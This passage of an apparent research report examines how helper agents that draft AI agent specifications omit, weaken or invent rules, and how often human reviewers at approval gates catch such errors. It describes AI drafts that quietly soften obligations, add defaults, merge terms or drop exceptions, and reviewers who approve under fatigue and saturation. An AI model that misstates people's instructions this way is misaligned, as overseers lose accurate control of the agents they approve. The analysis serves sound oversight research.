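One remedy is to fix the list of topics before the interview and require the helper agent to fill in an entry for each. The entry can be an answer, a reason why the topic doesn't apply, or the name of someone who will find out. Hazard analysts use forms with compulsory fields in a similar way. In the dataset agent's specification, the entry on data versions might be "Trend studies need the corrected version", and the entry on human subjects might be "Not applicable because the catalogue holds only satellite data". A reviewer who knows of a health survey in the catalogue can then object, but would have had no cue to do so if the document had omitted human subjects.

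CARE already specifies which subjects helper agents should ask about in each phase, but the memorandum doesn't require the artifact to show which of them went unanswered. Including this would let reviewers see where the interview stopped, even without time to read the transcript.

Some evidence suggests that giving reviewers specific things to look for helps. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), inspectors using a security-specific method found 92.4% of the planted omissions, while those using a comparison method found 32.2%. Fox and colleagues improved their model reviewers by having them list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The best version still missed most of the notes with omissions, flagging 36.9% of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct notes.

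The list a helper agent works from may be incomplete, and a completed form can look more thorough than it is. OntoAgent missed 31% of the hidden requirements even with a tree made for websites. Tripling the number of sample projects raised the share it found only from 69% to 73%, and adding more made its questioning slightly less efficient. A list drawn from past documents is also likely to omit what those documents overlooked.

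A language model can suggest additions. LENS, the system in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), reads interview transcripts, infers needs that nobody stated, and links each one to the passage behind it. On average, domain experts saw useful potential in 75% of its suggestions. A helper agent that did this would have to label such needs as its own proposals, because CARE forbids it to add new requirements without disclosing them. Experts could also write their own lists before reading the draft. If the target agent later fails in a way that no topic covered, the team should add that topic and ask the experts about it.

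## How drafting and normalising change an expert's meaning

Even when an expert answers every question fully, the draft can contain the wrong rule. After the interview, the helper agent summarises the answers, splits them into separate statements and normalises the wording. Any of these steps can change what a rule requires. Ramachandran and colleagues name "silently omitting constraints" as a risk when helper agents turn answers into artifacts.

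These errors should be easier to find than a topic nobody raised, because the interview transcript records what the expert said. Readers still miss them because the altered sentence is usually about the right subject and sounds sensible.

### Six kinds of change

*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), a study of how rewording a problem affects language models' answers, sets a useful standard for a faithful rewrite. The rewrite must keep the quantities, units and assumptions that a reader needs, and must not "drop, weaken, add, or replace operative constraints". A helper agent can fail to meet this standard in at least six ways. The examples here are invented and concern an agent that searches for Earth science data.

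| Change | Expert's statement | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Added requirement | Show each dataset's name and dates. | Show each dataset's name, dates and quality score. |
| Dropped exception | Use only global datasets, except for polar studies. | Use only global datasets. |
| Weakened or strengthened obligation | The agent must give the dataset's identifier. | The agent should give the dataset's identifier. |
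| Invented default or number | Don't return too many results. | Return at most ten results. |
| Merged terms | Filter by observation date, not publication date. | Filter by date. |
| Smoothed contradiction | One expert wants every match listed, and another wants only three. | List the most relevant matches. |

Templates encourage some of these changes. If the template has a field for the maximum number of results and the expert only said "not too many", the helper agent can ask the expert, leave the field empty or make up a number, and making up a number makes the document look most finished.

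Even without a template, a helper agent can misread an expert's request because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or deleting every number that occurs more than once. Only the person who made the request knows which they meant, so a helper agent that picks one without asking makes the decision for them.

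A smoothed contradiction is especially awkward at a gate. Both experts can approve "the most relevant matches" without discovering that they disagree.

### Three rules for a search agent

In this invented example, a scientist gives the helper agent three rules for an Earth science search agent. The first concerns embargoed data, which the owners have not yet released. The third concerns near-real-time and reprocessed satellite products, the quick and corrected versions from the earlier interview example.

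| Scientist's rule | Draft | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Never return embargoed data. | Avoid returning embargoed data where possible. | Weakened obligation |
| Ask the user when the request has no dates. | If the request has no dates, assume the last 30 days. | Invented default in place of a question |
| Keep near-real-time and reprocessed products apart. | List the latest version of each product. | Merged terms |

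In the first rule, "where possible" lets the agent decide when an exception is justified. The scientist could notice the change by comparing the draft with the transcript, but on a quick reading the rule looks suitably cautious. A developer might object because nobody can write a check for this rule without knowing which cases count as impossible.

Requirements engineers call a phrase like "where possible" a loophole. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a language model wrote deliberately flawed requirements, and people labelled the flaws they saw. They noticed some flaw in 90.9% of these requirements but never labelled a loophole correctly. The test probably included only a few loopholes, so this is only weak evidence that people find them hard to recognise.

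The scientist would probably spot the 30 days in the second rule, because they never mentioned a number. A month of data is also useless for studying a long-term trend. A developer might prefer the draft, since the search tool would always receive a date range and the agent wouldn't have to handle a reply from the user.

Anyone who doesn't know the data is likely to miss the third change. The latest version could be the near-real-time data, which has the newest observations, or the reprocessed data, which has the newest corrections. The agent might list one kind today and the other tomorrow. A developer may see "version" as a field in the catalogue and think the rule is clear.

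Experience did seem to matter in a test by Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*. They asked 26 people to write five requirements each for a programming tool, had GPT-4o revise them, and asked the same people to judge the revisions. Participants reported factual or logical errors in seven of the 130 revisions. Six of these reports came from the ten experienced participants, who judged only 50 revisions. GPT-4o may have made more errors in revising their requirements, but the less experienced participants may also have missed some.

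Suppose the reviewers approve the first rule as drafted, and the helper agent copies "avoid returning embargoed data where possible" into the target agent's prompt. A user asks for ocean salinity measurements from one expedition, and the only matching dataset is under embargo. The target agent could conclude that it has no alternative and return the dataset. The scientist would call this a clear violation, but the approved rule arguably allows it.

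The test author works from the same rule. An obvious test is a request that matches one released dataset and one embargoed dataset, with the released one as the correct answer, and the agent passes it. The author may not think to test a request that matches only embargoed data, or may decide that the agent can return such data with a warning. The scientist's original wording would have made it clear that the agent must not return the embargoed data.

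### How often specifications misstate the request

The best measurements of such errors come from data analysis. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 405 questions about business data, such as what would happen to customer losses if complaints fell by half. Each model had to turn each question into a declarative specification, which describes the desired analysis in named fields for software to carry out. The models also received a description of the data, the type of analysis and a few worked examples.

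Only 637 of the 1,215 specifications (52%) were correct. Of the 578 wrong ones, 58 wouldn't run, which people would notice, but the other 520 ran and misstated the request in some way.

Gathani and colleagues sorted the errors into nine classes. Four could stop the software from running:

- broken formatting or structure
- duplicated content
- missing parts
- fields used in the wrong role

The other five could produce a working program with the wrong analysis:

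- the wrong kind of analysis
- the wrong variables
- wrong goals or limits
- the wrong subset of the data
- wrong, missing or unnecessary settings

Some of these resemble the drafting errors above. In one case, the specification left out the question's limit of fewer than 15,000 advertising views a week. In another, the user asked to increase a score by 0.5, and the model set it to 0.5. In a third, the specification omitted the restriction to transactional emails, so the program calculated the opening rate for all emails, and nothing on the screen showed that the answer was to a different question.

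An agent specification is mostly prose, so the 52% can't serve as an estimate for helper agents. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind the current ones. Some of the questions were hard for people too. The two human coders initially disagreed about the meaning of 179 of the 405 questions, then resolved nearly all of those disagreements by discussion. A helper agent that writes its first interpretation straight into a draft skips that discussion.

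The models were poor at finding the errors afterwards. When asked whether a specification contained any error, their answers matched the human verdict 64% of the time. People had found errors in 44% of the specifications, so calling every one correct would have matched about 56% of the time. The models did even worse at identifying the kind of error.

The models were more useful once a person had named the error. When they were also given an explanation and examples of the correction, they reduced the number of wrong specifications from 578 to 238 and raised the share of correct ones to 80%. However, some repairs damaged neighbouring fields. One repair was supposed to change some rows and keep the rest for comparison, but it removed the rest from the analysis. A reviewer who asks for one correction at a gate should therefore also reread the surrounding rules.

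### What templates lose and add

Studies of template rewriting suggest that models omit more than they invent when they start from a finished document. In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) had models break seven requirements documents into single statements, then rewrite these in templates for different kinds of content. In the first step, usually less than 3% of the statements, and at most 9.2%, had no support in the source. But the statements' coverage of the source ranged from 35.6% for one document to 93.5% for another. After both steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had retained 52.7% to 84.2% of the content, depending on the document, while GPT-4o retained only 23.5% in its worst case.

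Some of that loss was deliberate, because the procedure was designed to remove repetition and vague material. Its templates allowed empty fields but prohibited unsupported additions. However, some valid statements also disappeared because they contained too little detail to fill a template. This is a danger for agent specifications because a prohibition can be very short. "Never return embargoed data", for example, has no user, purpose or sequence of steps to put in the other fields.

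Models seem to add more when they work from conversation, which is closer to a helper agent's job. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to extract only explicitly stated requirements from 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company. With the best settings it found all of them, but 27% of the 22 requirements it listed matched nothing in the reference list. With the worst settings, 59% of 37 matched nothing. These percentages are rough because the lists are short. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) points out that human analysts also add requirements from their own knowledge and miss others. A fair comparison would therefore need people working from the same transcripts.

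The template can also not suit the material. EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a common template, has five sentence patterns. For example, "When a request has no dates, the agent shall ask for them" follows the pattern for events. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), EARS could capture 37% to 79% of the relevant sentences in documents about models and datasets, and another template did only slightly better. A helper agent has to put the remaining sentences somewhere else or reword them to fit.

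There is less evidence about "must" turning into "should". In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared how often people and language models used words of obligation in texts. The models used "should" and "have to" less often than people, but used "must" and "cannot" at least as often. This gives no reason to think that models generally soften obligations. But the texts were mainly stories, answers and essays, and word counts can't show what happens to a particular "must" when a model rewrites a text.

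Software can also weaken an obligation by design. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a language model converts a written policy for an in-car assistant into rules that the software can enforce. One rule closes any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. If the software can't validate the details of a required action, it drops the obligation and keeps the rule as advice. This avoids sending invalid commands to the car, but the software should tell the policy's author which requirements are now only advice.

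### Checks that miss a changed rule

Ayon and colleagues counted content as retained if some rewritten statement was similar enough to the original. A measure like that could easily count "avoid embargoed data where possible" as a retained version of "never return embargoed data". In *ImReq*, Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues (2026) present a tool that rewrites requirements and displays two similarity scores. They warn that a high score can't rule out an inserted "not" or a changed number, and they leave the decision to the user.

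Having another model review the draft doesn't solve this. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model checked requirements against a list of quality criteria and almost always missed the incorrect ones. A model can check whether "assume the last 30 days" is clear and testable, but without the transcript it can't detect that the scientist wanted the agent to ask a question instead.

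Checking a program against the specification can be misleading too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a possibly faulty program, and asked for a formal specification that software could check. Some faulty programs passed because the specification was too weak to expose the fault, and others because the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification. A helper agent that reads tool documentation could make the second mistake. If the catalogue lists the latest version first, the agent may write this down as what the expert wants.

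Experts can also miss a weak specification. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it did not require the result to include all the common elements, so an empty result would always satisfy it. Expert reviewers rated the specification as strong, but automated tests revealed the gap. A search agent with the rule "return only released datasets that match the request" could also comply by returning nothing.

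### Repeated rewriting

A draft that fails a gate goes back to the helper agent, so a rule may go through several rewrites. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested repeated editing on documents from 52 fields, including accounting and crystallography. They asked a model to make a complicated edit and then reverse it, which should restore the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 scored between 94.2% and 96.8% for similarity to the original after one pair of edits, and between 71.5% and 80.9% after ten pairs. Most of the damage came from a few serious errors, and giving the models tools for editing files didn't help.

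The edits were harder than most corrections at a gate. In one, the model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them again. Changing a single line should do much less damage, and newer models may do better. The result is still a reason to compare a revised rule with the expert's original words as well as with the previous draft. Otherwise "never" could become "not normally" in one round and "avoid where possible" in the next, with each step looking like a minor rewording.

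### What normalising does well

Experts' own wording is often hard to use. Inthongsuk and colleagues give the example "Ability for the user to send, receive, and delete e-mail and attachments", which combines six capabilities and gives no way to test any of them. The tool ImReq can turn such a fragment into separate, complete requirements. In a blind comparison of ten requirements, ten software practitioners ranked a version by ImReq first in 99 of 100 cases and the original first in one. The practitioners hadn't written those requirements, so their rankings mainly measure clarity. After trying the tool on their own requirements, they rated it 4.2 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

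Participants in Mircea and colleagues' study also found the revisions clearer than their own wording, and 20 of the 26 reported no lost details. In 43% of cases, they said the revision included something important that they hadn't mentioned. Such additions are useful in an interview, as long as the helper agent labels them as its own.

A written specification also helps people find mistakes. When Gathani and colleagues had models write the program without a specification, the models often misread the goals and limits, and the mistakes were visible only in the code. With a specification, a person could find a missing limit by checking one field against the question.

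Normalising is particularly good at exposing inconsistent terms. In the search-agent example, the scientist might say "quick data", a colleague "near-real-time", and the developer "latest". No single interview would reveal the inconsistency, but it becomes visible when the helper agent has to choose one term for the whole specification. The agent should ask all three people whether they mean the same products before it replaces any of their terms.

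## How many errors human reviewers catch

Reviewers at a gate are supposed to find the missing and altered rules in a helper agent's draft. Ramachandran and colleagues haven't reported how many of these errors their reviewers find, so any estimate has to come from other work, mainly on requirements inspection, robotics and medicine.

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need to know how many errors a document contains, so they usually plant the errors themselves (seeded defects) and count how many the reviewers report. Student teams inspecting requirements and physicians checking AI-written messages both caught roughly one error in three. The two tasks have little in common, so the match is partly coincidence, but one in three is usable for rough calculations.

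### Inspection before language models

Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, gave nine independent teams the same requirements document with planted faults. It described a railway control system, and each team had three final-year students and six hours. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, later ran similar tests in Israel with two much shorter documents, two pages about a costume shop and three about a missile launcher. They reported these results alongside the railway figures:

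| Document | Students | Average for one team | All teams together |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Railway control | Final year | 35.1% | 77.8% (9 teams) |
| Costume shop | Final year | 38.9% | 83.3% (7 teams) |
| Missile launcher | Final year | 36.0% | 76.4% (8 teams) |
| Missile launcher | First year | 20.1% | 58.8% (7 teams) |
| Costume shop | First year | 22.9% | 62.1% (8 teams) |

The final-year teams found a little over a third of the faults in each document. Training mattered much more than extra time. Teams with 40 minutes for the costume shop document did about as well as teams with 20.

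The students had no special knowledge of railways or costume shops, so a subject-matter expert at a CARE gate should be better at catching false statements about the domain. But the students in the Israeli tests had just heard a lecture on the types of fault to look for, and CARE doesn't require anything similar.

Some faults were much harder to find than others. In the first costume-shop test, six of the seven teams found a contradiction between a requirement to list customers active over the last three years and a requirement to delete customer records after two years. Every team missed the same three of the 18 faults. Judging by the numbered list of planted faults, all three were omissions, including a missing definition of what an invoice contains.

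That result comes from only one short document, but it fits the earlier evidence that a topic nobody raised is hard to notice. In another test, the instructor forgot to tell students to look for missing information and functions, and they found so few of those faults that Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded the results.

Fagan's 82% at Aetna is far higher than any of these single-team figures, but it counts only errors that had been discovered, whereas the later experiments counted every planted fault. Fagan's teams also had a specification to check the design against, which reviewers at a gate don't have. The planted-fault experiments are therefore a better guide to how many errors gate reviewers will catch.

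### Judging what a rule allows

A clear guardrail can still permit something harmful. To notice this, a reviewer has to work out what the target agent could do while obeying the rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this with rules for a player in a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a mathematical notation for conditions over time, such as "reach the flag within 30 steps and always stay two squares away from opponents".

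The 62 participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game. The possible answers were that the rules guaranteed a win, that they allowed a loss, or that no plan could satisfy them. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

Participants leaned towards approving the rules. Most of their answers were right when the rules guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one.

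A reviewer could easily do the same with the draft rule "avoid returning embargoed data where possible" and approve it after thinking of one search where it works.

Thirteen of the participants were familiar with this kind of formal logic. They scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A team therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals need a second review.

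To test whether the notation explained participants' mistakes, Siu and colleagues showed some of the rules as indented English text, which is closer to the ordinary language of agent specifications, and others as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the data didn't show that they judged it more accurately.

In a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. Before approving a set of rules, participants in two of the three groups had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won. Before rejecting a set, they had to draw one path that obeyed the rules and lost. This roughly doubled the time they took, but their scores of 66% and 67% weren't significantly better than the 62% in the group that drew nothing.

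Accuracy averaged 65% across all groups, compared with 45% in the first experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second experiment had only two possible answers, so guessing alone would give 50%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Participants in the second experiment didn't do significantly worse on faulty rules than on sound ones, so the evidence for a tendency to approve is weaker than the evidence for low accuracy.

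One of the 55 participants in the follow-up read a rule in a promising way, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Guardrail reviewers could similarly ask what an agent would do if it wanted to cause harm without breaking any rule.

These percentages can't be applied directly to a gate. Most participants came from the general public, the game was new to them, and they had no part in writing the rules. A scientist who reviews a rule about embargoed data knows why it exists and has seen real cases. But the game defined winning and losing exactly, which made it simpler than real work in that respect. An expert's idea of a good answer is usually vaguer, so it is harder to tell whether a rule guarantees it.

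### Inspecting with ChatGPT's help

Reviewers at a gate might well ask a chatbot to help them check the draft. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of help in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* with 34 computer engineering students at the University of Florence. The students inspected 40 requirements for the video game Arkanoid, 21 of them flawed, and a week later 39 requirements for the game Snake, 19 of them flawed. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and the other half in the second.

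Students scored about 8% lower at detecting flaws when they used ChatGPT. The 95% intervals around the two averages overlapped, so the true effect could be smaller or absent. The score combines missed flaws with false alarms, so an 8% lower score doesn't mean that students caught 8% fewer flaws. ChatGPT didn't save them a significant amount of time.

Starting with ChatGPT may also have slowed learning. Students who first inspected without it improved by about 12% between sessions, after adjustment for other factors, compared with about 7% for those who started with it. Every student read the Arkanoid document first, so an easier second document could explain some of the improvement, but not the difference between the groups. Broccia and colleagues suspect that some students left part of the inspection to ChatGPT instead of reading closely themselves.

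Students who spent longer on inspections tended to score lower. Broccia and colleagues think this is because weaker or less motivated students took longer, not because reading slowly lowers scores. Still, a team that records how long its experts spend on each artifact shouldn't take a long time as proof that the review was good.

This experiment is less like a CARE gate than it looks, for two reasons. People wrote the requirements and ChatGPT helped inspect them, whereas at a CARE gate a helper agent writes the draft and people inspect it. The experiment also used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2025, and current models would probably give better advice.

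The flaws were also mostly wording problems, chosen from a list of nine types. One type was optional language such as "if possible", and students who learned to look for it would probably notice "where possible" in the embargo rule. But another type was any negative phrase, so the scientist's original rule, "never return embargoed data", would count as flawed too. Broccia and colleagues therefore also asked students which flaws were harmful. Using ChatGPT made practically no difference to those judgements.

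### Physicians checking AI drafts

Some medical studies are closer to a gate because experts check text that a language model has written in their own field. Biro and colleagues published one in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, apparently the same experiment on patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients in a simulation. Four replies contained significant errors:

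- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 missed any given error, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

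For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent it unedited, well below the share who missed the error. At least four physicians per draft must therefore have edited the message but left the error in place. A CARE team that counts edits to measure how carefully people review could be misled, because an expert may correct the style of a guardrail and still miss that it permits the wrong thing.

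The simulation didn't include a comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it can't show whether the AI drafts made physicians less careful. The messages were fictitious, and replying to patients is routine work that physicians do quickly. A gate review is rarer and should get more attention. But each physician saw only 18 short messages, whereas an expert at a gate may have to read dozens of rules in a single file.

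Physicians did much better at catching the one invented item in a study by Song, Park and colleagues, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025). Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced one kept it.

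Five out of six can't be used as a catch rate, because all six physicians were judging the same error. They also had the unusual advantage of having each written a note on the case already, so the invented splint would have conflicted with what they had recently worked out themselves. An expert who reviews a helper agent's draft weeks after the interview has a much weaker memory to rely on.

The drafts also contained six omissions. Song and colleagues checked the physicians' handwritten notes for the same items and found that 21 of 36 had left them out too. This suggests that many of the missing details weren't important, but it also means an expert's own account would be an unreliable check for such gaps. Song and colleagues didn't report how often the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts.

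Human editing improved the notes' ratings for conciseness but not for correctness or completeness. Three independent physicians rated the notes without knowing how they had been written. On a five-point scale, they gave the untouched drafts 4.45 for correctness and 4.34 for completeness, and the edited versions 4.38 and 4.23. The handwritten notes scored lower than both on these two measures. For conciseness, the edited notes came first and the untouched drafts last. These differences are small and the raters often disagreed about correctness, but they are a reminder that reviewers can also delete correct content. At a gate, a developer who shortens a guardrail could remove an exception that the expert had explained.

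Neither medical study involved documents that later control another system. Mistakes in programming do carry over into later work, and *Looks Fine to Me* tested whether people could find defects that had passed the automatic checks.

### What a second reviewer adds

A gate has at least two reviewers, so its catch rate should be higher than one person's. How much higher depends on whether the reviewers overlook the same errors.

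Suppose each of two reviewers catches one in three errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of them, so together they catch 5/9, or about 56%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they catch 1/3, the same as one reviewer alone.

Real reviewers usually fall in between. In the railway experiment, the average team found 35.1% of the faults. If nine such teams had missed faults independently, they should have found about 98% between them, but they found 77.8%.

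If some faults are hard for everybody, separate teams will miss the same ones even when they never speak. Kantorowitz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Any one team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest fault, and the chance falls in a straight line to zero as the faults get harder. For final-year students, it reaches zero after about 80% of the faults, so no number of teams would find the remaining fifth. The average chance across the findable faults is 45%, so one team would find 0.8 × 45%, or 36%, of all the faults, which is close to the measured rates.

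Under the same model, two teams find about 50% of the faults, compared with 59% if their results were completely independent and 36% if they overlapped completely. The final fifth of the faults may not be impossible to find, since the model is based on fewer than ten teams per experiment. In practice, though, a fault that only one team in fifty would notice is similar to one that can't be found.

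At a CARE gate, the expert and the developer know different things, so they should miss fewer of the same errors. But only one of them may be able to recognise a false statement about satellite data, in which case their two approvals include only one effective check of that statement. The team would need a second expert to get a second effective check.

Two experts can miss the same errors if they trained in the same group or attended the same interview. Reading the draft together makes this more likely, because one person's comment can direct the other's attention. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the helper agent, especially if both use the same language model.

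### Estimating how many errors remain

A team with two reviewers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors nobody has found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. If half of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that software engineers began using the method in inspections in 1992.

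In its simplest form, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that the two reviewers found, m is the number they both found, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one expert finds 12 errors in a reasoning policy, a second expert finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's 12 errors. If the second expert also found half of all the errors, the total is 20. The formula gives the same answer, 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the experts found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain.

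With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. If the experts had five errors in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, and seven errors would remain undetected. With seven in common, the total would be about 17, and two would remain undetected. The team also has to decide when two comments describe the same error, and one such decision can change the number in common by one.

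The more serious problem is that the formula assumes every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. Suppose the reasoning policy also has ten omissions on subjects that neither expert thought about. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 20, but the real total is 30. The team would expect 4 remaining errors when there are 14.

Errors that are merely hard to find have a similar effect. Both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, which makes m large relative to n₁ and n₂, and N too small. Under Kantorowitz and colleagues' model, two final-year teams reviewing a document with 100 errors would each find about 36, with about 22 in common. The formula would put the total at about 60. Since the teams would have found about 50 between them, this would suggest that ten errors remained when the real number was 50.

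Tests on real inspection data support this. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared estimates from several versions of the method with actual defect counts. These versions tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors, and many gates have only two or three.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. This requires records from earlier reviews, which a team building its first agent doesn't have. More elaborate versions also have drawbacks. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* points out that even the version earlier researchers considered the most accurate sometimes produced extreme outliers.

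At a CARE gate, the estimate could also be too high, because an expert and a developer look for different things and may have very few findings in common. If the expert finds 12 domain errors, the developer finds 10 tool errors, and only one error is on both lists, the formula gives a total of 120. That total mostly reflects how the two reviewers divide the work. The method makes more sense for two experts or two developers who review the same content.

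Reviewers can use the estimate only if they write their lists separately before discussing the draft. CARE's joint review doesn't require this, but requiring it would be a small change. A high estimate from two experts would then be a good reason to send the artifact back for another review. A low one shouldn't count in favour of approval, because two experts with the same blind spots would also produce a low estimate.

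## Why reviews become superficial

Students who inspect a document with planted faults know their job is to find faults. An expert at a stage gate also wants the project to move on, and can make that happen by signing the draft after barely looking at it. There are no published observations of CARE reviews, so the evidence on why people approve work without really examining it comes mainly from programmers who check AI-written code and users who approve an agent's actions one at a time.

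### Active reviewers who miss the defect

For *Looks Fine to Me*, researchers in Singapore and at MIT first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it. The interviewees often kept prompting, approving commands and asking for fixes without thinking about the content, and cared only whether the end result seemed to work. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only afterwards, such as one who found that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

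The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that did not make them fail in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the automatic checks, but much of this activity couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

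The 43 misses broke down as follows:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---:|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, mostly because they targeted their checks better, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

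Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the 39% isn't a general catch rate. One participant also said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and hadn't seemed worth more effort.

A gate review can look careful and still be superficial if the expert doesn't test the rules against specific cases. For example, an expert might reread the rule "avoid returning embargoed data where possible", ask the helper agent whether it is consistent with the other rules, and improve the wording. The expert would learn more by imagining a request that matches only embargoed data and asking what the rule allows.

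### Too much text and too little time

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on reading specifications. It reports interviews with 21 practitioners who use written specifications to guide coding agents. Seven read the specifications in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left the review mainly to agents. Eight of the 21 had built tools for this way of working, so the group probably cared more about specifications than most developers do. The interviews can't show whether the people who read everything caught more errors.

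*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

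The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved the extra work quickly. If so, a CARE team can't expect the same few experts to review twice as many drafts with the same care.

Agents make the problem worse by producing plans, explanations and records of their actions faster than anyone can read them (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, and warn that it can go unnoticed for a long time before it leads to a failure.

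Deadlines can leave reviewers too little time to review even a short document properly. Fagan's colleagues at IBM signed requirements because the date had arrived, and people who supervise AI describe something similar. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

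These are people's own accounts, and none of the studies varied the deadline. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. But the longer time includes fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't prove that longer checking led to the discovery. The student inspectors gained little from a longer session. A deadline probably does most harm when it stops people reading at all, and extra time won't help much if they don't know what to look for.

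### Repeated success and approval fatigue

People check less when earlier checks have found nothing. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The programming experiment gives some support to this account. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). The failure seems to have made them suspicious, and a single success may have reassured them.

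This is weak evidence, because the group with the correct task in between had only six people. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. However, the difference between the two sequences persisted after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, and they call it suggestive.

If the effect is real, a good helper agent makes its occasional errors harder for reviewers to catch. An expert who has just agreed with 30 correct rules would be less likely to notice that rule 31 says "where possible".

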